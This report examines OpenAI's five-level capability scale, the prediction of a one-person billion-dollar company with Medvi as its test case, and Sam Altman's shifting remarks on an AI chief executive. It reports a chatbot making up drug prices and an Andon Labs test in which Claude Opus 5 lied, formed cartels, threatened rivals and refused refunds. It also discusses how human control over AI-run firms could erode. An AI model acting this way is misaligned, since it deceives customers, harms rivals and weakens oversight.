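# OpenAI leaders on AI systems that run whole organizations

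## OpenAI's five-level scale and its top level, "Organizations"

OpenAI is the American company that makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman, its chief executive, founded it in 2015 with Elon Musk and several AI researchers. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Much of its recent work concerns agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision.

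Since 2024, OpenAI and its leaders have also described AI that can do the work of an organization, a billion-dollar company with one person in it, and a large company with an AI chief executive. These are separate claims about capability, headcount and who makes the decisions, and any one of them could come true without the others. The capability claim has the most official standing because it is the top of a five-level scale that OpenAI drew up to track its own progress.

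### How the scale became public

OpenAI's leaders showed the scale to staff at an all-hands meeting on 9 July 2024, and the news was public by 11 July, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Bloomberg first reported it in *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward ‘human-level’ problem solving*, relying mostly on a company spokesperson. Executives told employees that OpenAI was at level 1 and close to reaching level 2. Senior leaders had devised the levels, considered them a work in progress, and planned to collect feedback from employees, investors and the board.

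OpenAI's document gave each level a name and a single phrase. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists those phrases from the copy that Bloomberg reproduced. Bloomberg's article also contained fuller descriptions, which presumably came from the spokesperson rather than the document.

| Level | Name | Phrase in OpenAI's document | What Bloomberg added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | AI with conversational language | The kind of AI available in July 2024 |
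| 2 | Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Basic problems, solved as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days acting for a user |
| 4 | Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
| 5 | Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | Nothing |

Some of the additions matter. For example, aiding in invention is much easier than coming up with innovations. And because level 5 had no fuller description, other outlets supplied their own. Quartz wrote of AI that performs "the same amount of work as an organization", which is about how much work the AI does. CDO Magazine (2024) wrote of AI that can "operate an entire organization", which sounds more like being in charge of one. OpenAI's phrase doesn't favor either reading.

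Altman soon began explaining the levels in public. At a T-Mobile event in San Francisco on 18 September 2024, he said that o1, OpenAI's new reasoning model, was taking the company from level 1 to the beginning of level 2. He said this step had taken a while, but that the exciting thing about level 2 was that "it enables level three relatively quickly", Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) reported. Maginative's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path to Level* includes his outline of all five levels, which describes level 5 as the work of "an entire organization", so the word "entire" may be his own. The levels came up again in his talk with Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief, at the company's developer conference, according to a summary titled *OpenAI DevDay 2024* (2024). They also came up in a November interview with the start-up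 investor Y Combinator, which the newsletter Don't Fear AI summarized. None of these accounts has more than a line on the top level.

### An older picture of the same idea

People at OpenAI had been thinking along these lines for at least a year. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, told The Atlantic in 2023 that he pictured future AI as "an automated organization that does science and engineering and development and manufacturing", rather than as someone as smart as himself. The magazine's profile, *Does Sam Altman Know What He’s Creating?*, traces the idea to the bots OpenAI had built to play the video game Dota 2, which impressed Sutskever with how well they worked together. He imagined giving AI a rich model of the world and hundreds or thousands of robot bodies, with its constituent AIs communicating at high speed like bees in a hive. He called the result "an autonomous corporation"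 and mused that a single one would be as powerful as 50 Apples or Googles.

Sutskever described something far more specific than level 5, and far bigger. He left OpenAI in May 2024, two months before the staff meeting, and nothing on the public record connects his remarks to the scale. They are decent evidence of what an "organization" made of AI meant to one senior person there, but they do not define the term for the company.

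### What level 5 leaves open

It is unclear whether level 5 means one system or many. Sutskever's hive consists of many systems. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on companies whose workers and managers are all AIs, describes an arrangement in between, in which a central AI keeps sending out specialized copies of itself and absorbing what they learn. The essay includes a warning that its author is only 25% sure this picture is roughly right. A single system working through the tasks one after another would also fit OpenAI's phrase. The distinction matters for measuring progress because, if a group of agents counts, level 5 might be little more than level 3 with good coordination software, and somebody could reach it by connecting existing products.

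The difficulty of level 5 also depends on which organization is meant. A bakery with four staff has perhaps a few hours of desk work a week, such as ordering flour, drawing up the rota and paying taxes. The rest is baking, which is physical work. So either level 5 requires robots, or it covers only desk work and the bakery is a very easy case. A car maker is a hard case even without the factory floor, since its desk work includes designing vehicles, managing hundreds of suppliers and satisfying safety regulators in every country where it sells. Under a literal reading of "the work of an organization", a system reaches level 5 as soon as it can handle the smallest organization anyone is willing to count. The level is only interesting if it means something like "most ordinary companies", which OpenAI's phrase does not specify.

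The scale does not make clear whether people would still direct an AI at level 5. Axios pointed out in July 2024 that the scale makes no reference to AI acting on its own initiative without human direction. Bloomberg's description of level 3 mentions a user on whose behalf the agent acts, while the definition of level 5 mentions no one. That omission is weak evidence that people would have no role, because the whole definition is one phrase long. An AI could do all the work of an organization and still answer to people, as human organizations already answer to owners, trustees or a ministry.

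The word "operate" is misleading here because doing an organization's work is different from being in charge of it. A contract manufacturer may assemble every phone that a brand sells but have no say in which phones to make. An AI could likewise draft the budget, rank job candidates and recommend closing a plant, while people keep the authority to approve or reject what it proposes.

But management is part of an organization's work, so a system that could do all of that work could also produce the decisions. If a board approves hundreds of recommendations it cannot check, its control is mostly formal. *What fully automated firms will look like* raises this problem for shareholders, who would know "roughly nothing" compared with an AI workforce that knows everything about the firm. Such a capable system would probably make it harder for people to keep control. Owners and boards would still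 have to hand over their authority or fail to protect it, though, and the scale includes no prediction that they will. Altman's later remarks about an AI chief executive are a separate claim because they concern this transfer of authority.

### A year of accounting

Suppose a haulage firm with 200 employees gives all its accounting to an AI for a year. The system enters invoices, chases late payers, runs the payroll, closes the books each month and prepares the annual accounts, which the finance director signs. Is the system at level 3 or level 5?

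It looks like level 3. The AI acts for a user, as Bloomberg's agents do, but for a year rather than several days. If the firm used to buy this service from a bookkeeping practice with a dozen staff, however, the AI has replaced an organization, and it seems fair to say that it is doing the work of one. The system is the same in both cases, and a scale of AI capability should not depend on how the firm previously got its bookkeeping done.

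Level 3 is still the better answer, because the bookkeeping practice also found clients, set its fees, trained its juniors and answered for its mistakes. The AI performs one function, very reliably, towards a goal that someone else has set. It would start to look like level 5 if it had to settle conflicts between functions. For example, it might cut off credit to a slow-paying customer whom the sales team wants to keep, then rework the routes and the drivers' shifts to fit the lost business. On this reading, coordination separates the top level from the third, and length of time matters little. The reading is sensible, but OpenAI's phrase doesn't state it.

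### Two problems with the ladder

There is a good case that the upper levels of the scale describe superintelligence, although Bloomberg's headline presented it as a measure of progress toward "human-level" problem solving. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many general fields, and he distinguishes three forms. Speed superintelligence thinks as a person does but much faster, quality superintelligence thinks much better, and collective superintelligence owes its performance to the joining of many smaller minds. A level 2 system that solves doctorate-level problems in a fraction of the time, with better recall than any human and expertise in many fields, arguably already has the speed form. A level 4 system that invents what people have failed to invent might have the quality form. Level 5, in which many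 AI parts do the work of a whole institution, resembles the collective form.

OpenAI could answer that it means systems about as good as human inventors and human organizations, and no better. How well that answer works depends on which organization the AI is meant to match. Bostrom's collective form requires performance far beyond anything that exists today. An AI version of a four-person bakery would not come close to that, but Sutskever's equivalent of 50 Googles plainly would. So the objection is strong if level 5 means AI on the scale Sutskever describes, and weak if it means AI that can run a small business.

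The other, more basic problem is that the word "levels" implies a known order in which each level builds on the last. Plenty of organizations run grocery stores, taxi companies and factories without employing anyone with a doctorate, and many people who could not solve a doctorate-level problem are good at acting on someone's behalf for several days. It is hard to see why an AI must be able to invent before it can run a taxi company, or why it must be able to work alone for a week before it can invent. The five descriptions may be different uses of AI that could appear in any order or in odd combinations, such as a system that runs a firm but never has a new idea.

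Google DeepMind's researchers published a rival scale in November 2023 that largely avoids this problem. Its grades run from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman", so each is a higher degree of the same thing. The early steps on OpenAI's scale did come in the predicted order, with reasoning models in 2024 and useful agents after them. Altman had argued for that order on the grounds that reasoning makes agents possible. The reports of his talks contain no comparable argument for putting Organizations above Innovators.

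### Where AGI falls on the scale

AGI, which OpenAI exists to build, does not appear on the scale. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked in Fortune whether the company would claim AGI at level 5, at level 4 when an AI helps to cure cancer, or at some future level 6. She suspected that the vagueness might be deliberate, because OpenAI's board had the power to determine when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences did not cover technology that counted as AGI. A scale that did not mark AGI left the board free to decide. That motive has since weakened, because the AGI clause with Microsoft appeared to end on 27 April 2026, according to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

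The Decoder, a German AI news site, had equated the charter's AGI with level 5, but the two match loosely at best. An AI could do everything a small translation agency does and still be worse than people at most economically valuable work. It could also outperform individual workers at most jobs and still be unable to run a large company.

Altman came closest to answering Goldman's question in a Bloomberg interview published on 5 January 2025, which PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* quotes. He said AGI had become "a very sloppy term" and that, for each of the five levels, one could find people who would call it AGI. He hoped the levels would give "more specific grounding" on progress than a yes-or-no question could. That goal is reasonable, but he didn't answer the question, and the Microsoft agreement still required a yes-or-no answer at the time. Axios had already warned that AI companies might only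 be replacing one vague term with others, since "reasoning" could prove as hard to define as AGI, and the top level supports that warning more than any other.

Whether OpenAI kept using the scale after that interview is unconfirmed. Altman has since used other public markers. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* lists his dated goals for an automated AI researcher, and in a 2026 note he and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki set out a "third phase" for the company. They also wrote in the note that "entirely automating everything" is not the future they want, according to TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*.

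By December 2026, AI had reached the first four levels as OpenAI's document words them. Agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and models had solved famous open problems in mathematics. AI had not reached Level 5 if that level requires doing all the work of an ordinary company, though it might already have been able to do all the work of a small enough organization.

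## The billion-dollar company with one employee

The prediction of a billion-dollar company with one employee comes from a conversation between Sam Altman and Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit. Altman expected "10-person companies with billion-dollar valuations pretty soon", as quoted in *The One-person Billion-dollar Company* (Armstrong, 2024). He said that he and some friends who also run technology companies had a betting pool on the first year a one-person billion-dollar company would exist. Such a company would have been "unimaginable without AI", he said, "and now will happen". The remarks spread in early 2024, though *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?* (Confino, 2024) places the conversation at a conference the previous September. A unicorn is a start-up that investors value at $1 billion or more before it goes public.

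### What would count

Altman was talking about a company's value, not its yearly sales. He used the word "valuations" for the ten-person firms, and Confino understood the one-person version the same way. Value and sales can differ widely. A food wholesaler that sells $1 billion of groceries a year and keeps 1% of it as profit might be worth $150 million. PYMNTS's *The Weekender* puts the valuation of Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor, at $29.3 billion in late 2025, when its yearly sales were running at about $1 billion.

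"One person" is harder to define. A founder with no employees can still use freelance engineers, a law firm, an advertising agency and another company's warehouse, and Altman didn't specify whether those people count. If they don't count, a founder could in principle qualify without any AI by buying every service from outside. Dan Sutera, a start-up founder whom Confino interviewed, wanted an asterisk next to anyone who got there by using contractors and would save the prize for a true one-person shop.

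The ten-person company was less new than it sounded. Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for roughly $1 billion in 2012. WhatsApp had about 55 when Facebook struck a deal for up to $19 billion in 2014, according to Nolan (2026), in *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams*. That is about $345 million per employee, years before ChatGPT, and Altman's ten-person firm would need only $100 million per employee. Even the one-person firm has a partial precedent. In 2008 Markus Frind was the only employee of his dating website, Plenty of Fish, which made $10 million in profit. By the time it sold for $575 million in 2015, it had about 75 employees.

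### Doubts from 2024

Most of the investors in Confino's article expected a one-person unicorn, and their reservations were mainly about what kind of business it would be. Consumer software was the favorite because a founder can build the product once and then update it. Alex Gurevich of Javelin Venture Partners also named online shops that sell directly to consumers, and thought the company probably wouldn't sell AI. Business software looked less promising because corporate customers expect regular service and better security.

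Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University who studies trust in AI, expected founders to keep AI away from tasks where a mistake could be disastrous, such as reading a contract with a major client. The investor James Currier preferred to talk about a three-person unicorn because he thought people who work alone get lonely and make bad decisions.

Armstrong, writing for the business newsletter Every, was more interested in competition. He saw a paradox in AI tools that everybody can use, and thought the real advantages were trust and distribution (a way of reaching customers). This seems right, because if one person with a few subscriptions can build a product, so can others. He also pointed out that the prediction could come true in a good world, where people can build whatever they imagine, or in a bad one, where most people's jobs have become irrelevant and an elite holds power.

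### Medvi

On 2 April 2026 The New York Times profiled Medvi, the company that most people now cite as the test case. Medvi sells weight-loss drugs online, mainly GLP-1s, the class that includes Ozempic and Wegovy. Matthew Gallagher launched it from his home in Los Angeles in September 2024 with $20,000 and no employees. According to *The One-Person Billion-Dollar Company Is Here*, PYMNTS's summary of the profile, Medvi had $401 million in sales in 2025, 250,000 customers and a net profit margin of 16.2%, and was on track for $1.8 billion in sales in 2026. The Times checked revenue and profit against the company's financial records. Apart from Gallagher, the only employee was his younger brother, Elliot.

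AI did a lot of the work that Medvi kept in-house. Gallagher used ChatGPT, Claude and Grok for code and website copy, image and video generators for the advertisements, and a voice tool for talking to customers. He also built AI systems to track the company's performance. The customer service chatbot made up drug prices, which Gallagher honored, and described products that did not exist.

Two partner firms, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, supplied the licensed doctors, prescriptions, pharmacies, shipping and regulatory compliance. Buntz (2026) notes in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* that Medvi also used contract engineers, account managers and outside agencies. So Gurevich's guess about online shops was good, and Dhar's was too, because other companies' staff handled the tasks where an error could hurt a patient.

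Altman told the Times by email that he appeared to have won the bet with his friends and "would like to meet the guy". But the Times acknowledged that Medvi was "technically not" a one-person billion-dollar company, because of the brother and the contractors, and that it had no official valuation.

The economist Tyler Cowen, who in 2025 had forecast companies run by two or three people, did not mind that the brother also worked there. "If the two are closely genetically related still I will count this," he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Sam Altman's prediction has come through*. He is right that a second employee matters little. The contractors, the partner firms and the missing valuation are bigger problems for the claim that the prediction has come true.

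### Two hundred million dollars a head

Medvi's 2025 sales come to about $200 million per employee. Hims & Hers, an established rival in online medicine, had $2.4 billion in sales and 2,442 employees, or a little under $1 million per employee. On this measure Medvi looks about 200 times as productive, a gap so large that it should arouse suspicion. Some AI companies whose main product is software are a useful comparison. The figures below all come from PYMNTS.

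| Company | Yearly sales | Employees | Sales per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medvi (2025) | $401 million | 2 | About $200 million |
| Midjourney, AI images (2023) | $200 million | 40 | $5 million |
| Cursor, AI coding (late 2025) | $1 billion | Over 300 | Just over $3 million |
| Lovable, AI app building | $400 million | 146 | About $2.7 million |
| Hims & Hers (2025) | $2.4 billion | 2,442 | About $1 million |

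(The Midjourney, Cursor and Lovable figures are annual rates rather than a full year's sales.)

These three AI companies are experts in the technology, and their products cost little to copy. If AI alone explained Medvi's number, theirs should be close to it. Medvi's is at least 40 times higher, and outsourcing is by far the most likely reason. Hims & Hers counts any pharmacists or packers on its payroll among its 2,442 employees, while the people who do those jobs for Medvi's customers are counted at other firms.

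Medvi's 16.2% margin on $401 million in sales left about $65 million in profit, so it spent about $336 million. Two salaries can't account for much of that. Most of it presumably paid for drugs, doctors, shipping and advertising, which all involve other people's work. If each dollar of Medvi's sales took as much labor as a dollar at Hims & Hers, the business would take the work of about 400 people. That number is only illustrative, because AI probably did save some labor and the two companies sell different things.

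Researchers at Harvard Business School and INSEAD found a more modest effect of AI on headcount. In a working paper cited by PYMNTS, they estimate that AI start-ups have about 25% fewer employees than comparable firms, with similar valuations.

### What Medvi might be worth

The $1.8 billion figure is a forecast of sales. Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* raised this objection first, arguing that investors, an acquisition offer or the stock market normally establish a company's value, and Medvi had none of these. To be worth $1 billion on its 2025 results, Medvi would have to be valued at about 15 times its profit, which is not outlandish for a company growing this fast. If it reached $1.8 billion in sales at the same margin, its profit would be about $290 million, and a valuation of three and a half times profit would be enough to reach $1 billion.

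But a buyer pays 15 times profit only if the profit looks likely to last, and Medvi's legal trouble bears on that. The company sells compounded drugs, which pharmacies mix themselves. US law generally bars pharmacies from copying approved drugs this way, with exceptions such as shortages. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had declared the shortages of both main GLP-1 ingredients over by February 2025, and many sellers moved to "personalized" mixtures with additions such as vitamin B12. On 1 April 2026, the day before the profile appeared, the agency warned that such a mixture may still be "essentially a copy", Buntz reports.

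The FDA had also written to Medvi directly, in a warning letter of 20 February 2026 that objected to marketing that falsely suggested Medvi made the drugs itself and that the FDA had approved or evaluated them. On 20 March a class action in California accused Medvi of profiting from spam sent by its affiliates, outside marketers who earn a fee for bringing in customers. The suit seeks $1,000 per email for a class of at least 100,000 people. At one email each, that would come to $100 million, more than Medvi's profit for 2025, though the claim is unproven and such suits often settle for much less.

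The marketing drew the angriest criticism. Dupré, a reporter at the technology site Futurism, had investigated Medvi in May 2025 and found it passing off photos of real people as its patients. One supposed customer, "Michael P", was a Reddit user who had lost weight in the 2010s after giving up alcohol, and his face had been altered, apparently with AI. The Times mentioned the altered photos and reported that Gallagher had since replaced them with pictures of real customers. Dupré wrote in *Why Is the New York Times Laundering the Reputation of a Sleazy AI Startup* that this was wrong. In March 2026 the site again showed a "Michael P", with a different body, and some of the new pictures bore clear signs of AI generation. Buntz found more than 5,000 active Medvi advertisements on Meta's platforms, many under the names of doctors, such as "Professor Albust Dongledore", who apparently don't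 exist.

Gallagher blamed affiliates, and told Business Insider that they placed "maybe 30%" of the advertising. In a statement of 8 April he said that the FDA's letter concerned an affiliate's website and that his company "has never received a letter from the FDA". He also said that Medvi had only recently learned of the invented doctors and now prohibited such advertising. But the FDA addressed its letter to "MEDVi, LLC dba MEDVi". Dupré asked Medvi whether that was Gallagher's company, but reports in *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients* that it did not reply.

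The Times added an editor's note and updated the article to cover the FDA letter and the class action. In *New York Times Makes Substantial Changes to Article*, Dupré quotes the editors: "Our piece should have included that information". Techdirt had called for a full retraction.

Techdirt also argued that Medvi's success had very little to do with AI. This is overstated, and hard to reconcile with its other complaint that AI let the company and its affiliates produce deceptive advertising faster and more cheaply than any human team could. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent AI skeptic, more accurately called Medvi a "warning sign" of how people can abuse AI. Armstrong had identified trust and distribution as the scarce things. Medvi bought distribution with advertisements, and most of the complaints are about how it gained trust.

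The number of advertisements fell from over 5,000 to roughly 2,800 after reporters asked about them, and on 10 April Medvi removed the two doctors then listed on its website. PYMNTS was still using the April figures in August 2026 and gave no valuation. Whether Medvi is on course for $1.8 billion remains unconfirmed.

### Smaller, cleaner cases

Other founders come closer to working alone, but their companies are much smaller. Ben Broca started a company in December 2025 that sells AI tools to entrepreneurs. It had 10,000 paying customers within months and expected $10 million in revenue for 2026, with no employees besides him, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. AI handles his email, customer questions, refunds and much of his coding, which makes his company a better example than Medvi of AI replacing staff. He has raised $30 million.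 If his investors took a typical share of the company, between 10% and 20%, they valued it at $150 million to $300 million, well short of $1 billion.

Maor Shlomo built Base44, a service that lets people create software by describing it to a chatbot, in four months. The website company Wix bought it for $80 million in June 2025. Shlomo gave AI agents much of the work of a product manager, a tester and a marketer, but he shut down his customer support bot after two weeks because he found he needed to read the complaints himself. He had nobody to watch the servers overnight, so he set an alarm for every two or three hours. He told Nolan that he sold partly because growing further required consumer marketing skills that Wix had and he didn't.

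Large one-person companies are becoming more common. Thousands of one-person businesses on the payment service Stripe have more than $1 million in revenue. Their number doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the number with more than $10 million tripled. Not all of this is due to AI. J.P. Eggers, who teaches entrepreneurship at New York University, told Nolan that new companies have been shrinking for 20 years. He said they used to have seven to nine people after a year, but had only three or four just before the latest AI tools arrived. They shrank partly because hiring outside contractors became easier.

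### Few employees and little human work

A company's headcount depends on where it draws its legal boundary, so it doesn't measure how much of the work people still do. If Medvi bought OpenLoop and CareValidate, its headcount would rise from two to include everyone at those firms, while the AI kept writing the same copy and answering the same customers. Hims & Hers could sharply raise its sales per employee by moving nearly all its staff to contracting firms, without automating any task. A better measure would count the human hours behind each order, including hours at partner firms, but no such figure exists for Medvi.

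The plaintiff in a lawsuit against OpenLoop, who bought weight-loss pills through Medvi, alleges that the pills don't work and describes Medvi as one of at least a dozen nearly identical storefronts running on OpenLoop's systems. Medvi is not a defendant, and the allegations are unproven. If the description is accurate, though, OpenLoop is a good part of the organization that serves Medvi's customers, and Medvi is closer to its sales department. AI that does most of a sales department's work is impressive, but it falls well short of level 5 on OpenAI's scale.

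AI was not in charge of these companies either. Gallagher picked the market, chose the partners, hired his brother and decided to honor the prices his chatbot had invented. Broca told the Journal that he likes making every decision himself. The founders have handed over or outsourced almost everything except the chief executive's job, which is the job an AI would do if it ran the company.

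## An AI chief executive

Altman has talked about handing his own job to an AI. He went into the most detail in an interview with Tyler Cowen, recorded before an audience at the Progress Conference on 17 October 2025 and released as a podcast on 5 November. Press reports such as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman* (2025) focused on one striking line. The transcript, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), includes the qualifications around it.

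### The exchange with Cowen

Cowen asked how to reorganize an institution around GPT-6 or GPT-7, rather than have its top people use the models as add-ons. Altman said he had thought about this mostly for companies, and that it would be "shame on me" if OpenAI was not "the first big company run by an AI CEO". Cowen assumed he meant parts of the company, such as the finance department. "No, the whole thing," Altman said, though he added that "eventually it should get to the whole thing". He described a thought experiment in which he imagines an AI that runs OpenAI much better than he could, "which clearly will happen someday", and works backwards to find what stands in the way.

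Altman gave no date for the AI CEO, only a timescale for a smaller claim. When Cowen asked how soon AIs would run 85% of a single division, and not a tiny one, Altman answered "some small single-digit number of years, not very far". If that means two to four years, he was predicting it would happen between late 2027 and late 2029.

The 85% was Cowen's number, and neither man said what it was a percentage of. If a finance department made 1,000 decisions a month, AI could make 850 of them, such as approving expenses and matching invoices to orders, while people still made all the important ones, such as how much to borrow and which projects to cut.

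Altman then asked Cowen when he could tell "Mr. AI CEO" to take over. Cowen thought it was tricky because a chief executive's public role keeps getting more important. Altman replied that if he could pretend to be a politician, an AI could too. But he was willing to suppose that he would keep the public role and the AI would do the rest, "making the good decisions, figuring out what to do".

Cowen forecast billion-dollar companies "run by two or three people with AIs" in about two and a half years, or roughly spring 2028. He used to say one year, but had moved the date because he was more pessimistic about the humans, not the AI. Altman agreed "on all of those counts", then said, "I think the AI can do it sooner than that." He probably meant that AI would be capable of it before people were ready, because he went straight on to talk about trust. He said people trust other people much more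 than AI "even if they shouldn't", and want a human doctor even when the AI doctor is better. Society and a company's own staff might take "much longer" to get comfortable, he said. Landymore, in the Futurism article *Sam Altman Says That in a Few Years, a Whole Company Could*, instead took Altman's "sooner" as a shorter timeline for such companies.

He was more cautious elsewhere in the interview. He said OpenAI was "very far" from having an AI-driven replacement for its own email and Slack messages because it had not tried. He also doubted that GPT-6 would have the intangible knowledge of other countries that OpenAI gets from human experts. A chief executive who negotiates with foreign governments needs that knowledge.

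### Ability, gain and acceptance

Altman never laid out a formal argument for an AI CEO, but the idea seems to need three premises:

1. **Ability.** AI will come to make a chief executive's decisions better than the human who makes them now.
2. **Gain.** A company will do better if it follows the AI's decisions.
3. **Acceptance.** Staff, customers and the law will accept the arrangement.

In the Gizmodo article *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day*, Novak (2026) argues that chief executives may be the easiest people to replace with AI. His evidence is a test by Andon Labs, a research company that has AI models run a simulated vending machine. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made more money than any other model the lab had tested, but it also lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Claude's results had dipped with an earlier version, after Anthropic removed some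 training in business skills. Andon thinks that training had made the model both more profitable and more dishonest.

The difficulty would be worse in a large company than in a vending machine business. A company that followed such a system might report excellent profits for a year or two and then face antitrust lawsuits. So the gain premise requires an AI that makes money legally, and a test that ranks models by earnings can't establish that a model does so.

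### What Altman has said since

In early 2026 Altman still held to the idea, telling Forbes that his succession plan was to hand OpenAI's leadership to an AI and that he "would never stand in the way of that", according to Agarwal (2026), in *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI*. Later in February, at a summit in New Delhi, he said that superintelligence would "at some point on its development curve" run a major company better than any executive, "certainly me". Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI*, reported for Fortune that this would happen soon. Altman did say that early superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, but the early versions could arrive well before one that runs a company better than any executive.

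By July Altman sounded quite different. On the investing podcast Invest Like the Best, he said people want to know who will answer for a company's decisions, and that "they don't really want an AI CEO". He said he would rather deal with a person than an AI for almost everything, and compared this to readers wanting to know about the person behind a novel. He also said the world may need a new word for a kind of judgment that people are very good at and "that AIs seem to really deeply struggle with". These quotations come from Business Insider's report, as quoted in The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO*. The podcast's show notes don't list an AI CEO among the topics. The closest is a three-minute segment on AI and jobs, so he may have made the remark in passing.

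In a New York Times interview on 18 November, Altman said that he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, agree that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*. He said that people in Silicon Valley increasingly contemplate or advocate doing so, and that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. He and Brockman differ over the risks and the steps needed to prevent a loss of control, but are working towards a shared position. In EconoTimes' account, he did not say which of them is more worried or which safeguards each prefers. In August, he had said that people should "deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026).

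| Statement | Ability | Gain | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succession plan (February 2026) | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| New Delhi speech (February 2026) | Restated | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| People "don't really want an AI CEO" (July 2026) | Stands | Weakened, if customers or investors stay away | Withdrawn, at least for now |
| AIs "struggle" with a kind of judgment (July 2026) | Weakened | Weakened | Not addressed |
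| Handing over control is a "terrible idea" (November 2026) | Stands | Stands | Undesirable, if an AI CEO counts as handing over control |

The remark about judgment was about AI as it was in July 2026. It is a reason to expect an AI CEO later rather than sooner, but it is compatible with having one "someday".

It is less clear how the November statement applies to an AI CEO, because the statement concerns who controls the future, and one company with an AI CEO need not threaten human control. People are still in control if the board understands what the system is doing and can switch it off. But if a few hundred large companies had AI CEOs and their boards could no longer tell good decisions from bad ones, control would have passed to AI by accident, which is one of the two routes Altman described. He had told Cowen in 2025 that it would be "a good thing for society" for AI to run large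 companies with only two or three people. That is consistent with the November statement only if those few people are really in control.

### The executive who never reads

At a hypothetical furniture maker, an AI sends the chief executive 40 recommendations a week on prices, hiring, suppliers and which factory to expand. Every Friday she approves all 40 without opening them. She spends the rest of her time giving interviews and answering shareholders' questions. It is unclear whether she or the AI runs the company.

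If an AI CEO is a system that makes the decisions a chief executive now makes, this company has one. Its human chief executive approves the decisions, but they would all be the same if her approvals were automatic. She is still the one shareholders sue, journalists call and the board fires, so she answers for decisions she doesn't make. The founder of Medvi was briefly in a similar position when he honored drug prices that his chatbot had invented.

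She has a veto, but it matters less than it seems. British monarchs can refuse to sign a bill into law, but none has done so since 1708, and people don't think the King decides the rate of income tax. An unused veto can still have an effect if the other side avoids proposing what the holder would reject. Hers doesn't have that effect, because she can't object to recommendations she hasn't read. If she read two of the 40 at random each week and sometimes rejected one, she would have some influence over all of them.

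Her company is very close to what Altman proposed to Cowen, in which a human represents the company in public and an AI makes the decisions. It also satisfies the letter of his July 2026 statement, because a person is responsible for what the company does. The statement therefore rules out giving an AI the title of chief executive but still allows an AI to make the decisions.

The public might not put up with this. People who want a person to be responsible presumably want one who thought about the decision, and "I didn't read it" would be a terrible answer after a factory closure. Landymore suggests that executives could also use an AI as cover, justifying harsh and unpopular changes by saying that an impartial model chose them. The company would then have a human at the top who accepted no responsibility, which is worse than either an ordinary chief executive or an openly artificial one.

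### What company law requires

OpenAI's main operating company is a Delaware corporation, as are most of the largest American companies. Delaware's General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being, so an AI cannot sit on the board, which has ultimate authority over the business. The law does not require this of officers, the executives who run the company under the board, including the chief executive. It leaves their titles and duties to the company's bylaws and board.

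Delaware's corporate statute is written on the assumption that officers are persons of some kind, so it falls well short of permitting an AI chief executive. An AI system is not a legal person and can't owe duties to shareholders or pay damages. A court would probably treat an "AI CEO" as software and ask which humans decided to rely on it. The safer arrangement under Delaware law would be a human officer who takes the AI's advice on nearly everything, with a board that supervises them both.

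The furniture executive would be in more trouble, because Delaware's courts hold officers to the same duties of care and loyalty as directors. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, grossly negligent for approving its sale after a two-hour meeting. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive, had signed the merger agreement at a party without reading it. Delaware has since let companies protect directors, and to a lesser extent officers, from paying damages for carelessness. But the protection doesn't cover bad faith, and a policy of never reading anything might well count as bad faith.

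Federal law adds another obstacle for companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States, because their chief executives must certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report. An executive who signs without reading the report is making a false statement, even if every number in it is right.

### Boast, convenience or consistency

Landymore called the 2025 remark "another classic big boast" from Altman, whose grand promises had helped OpenAI reach a valuation of hundreds of billions of dollars while it lost billions every quarter. The lack of a date and the admission that OpenAI hadn't tried to automate even its internal messages support this reading. But a boast doesn't usually come with a warning that customers and staff may resist the product for years. Altman also repeated the idea twice in February, once as a plan for his own replacement.

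The Next Web suggests that the July reversal was convenient for Altman. A message that humans remain irreplaceable suits him when people blame his tools for job cuts, and he has softened other predictions too. He once warned that AI would eliminate entire classes of jobs, and now says he is delighted to have been wrong about the short-term effect on entry-level work. The suspicion is plausible, but he would have the same motive to say this if he believed it. The timing is slightly better evidence against his sincerity, because it is odd that he became more doubtful about AI models' judgment between February and July, when the models were improving. But he may have seen agents make bad decisions during those months.

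Read charitably, Altman distinguished all along between what AI can do and what people will accept from it, and the transcript supports that reading well. Besides the AI doctor, he told Cowen that AI would one day write a perfect poem "and you won't care", because readers care that a person wrote it. He made almost the same point about novels in July. His statement that people don't want an AI CEO is therefore much less of a reversal than the headlines suggested.

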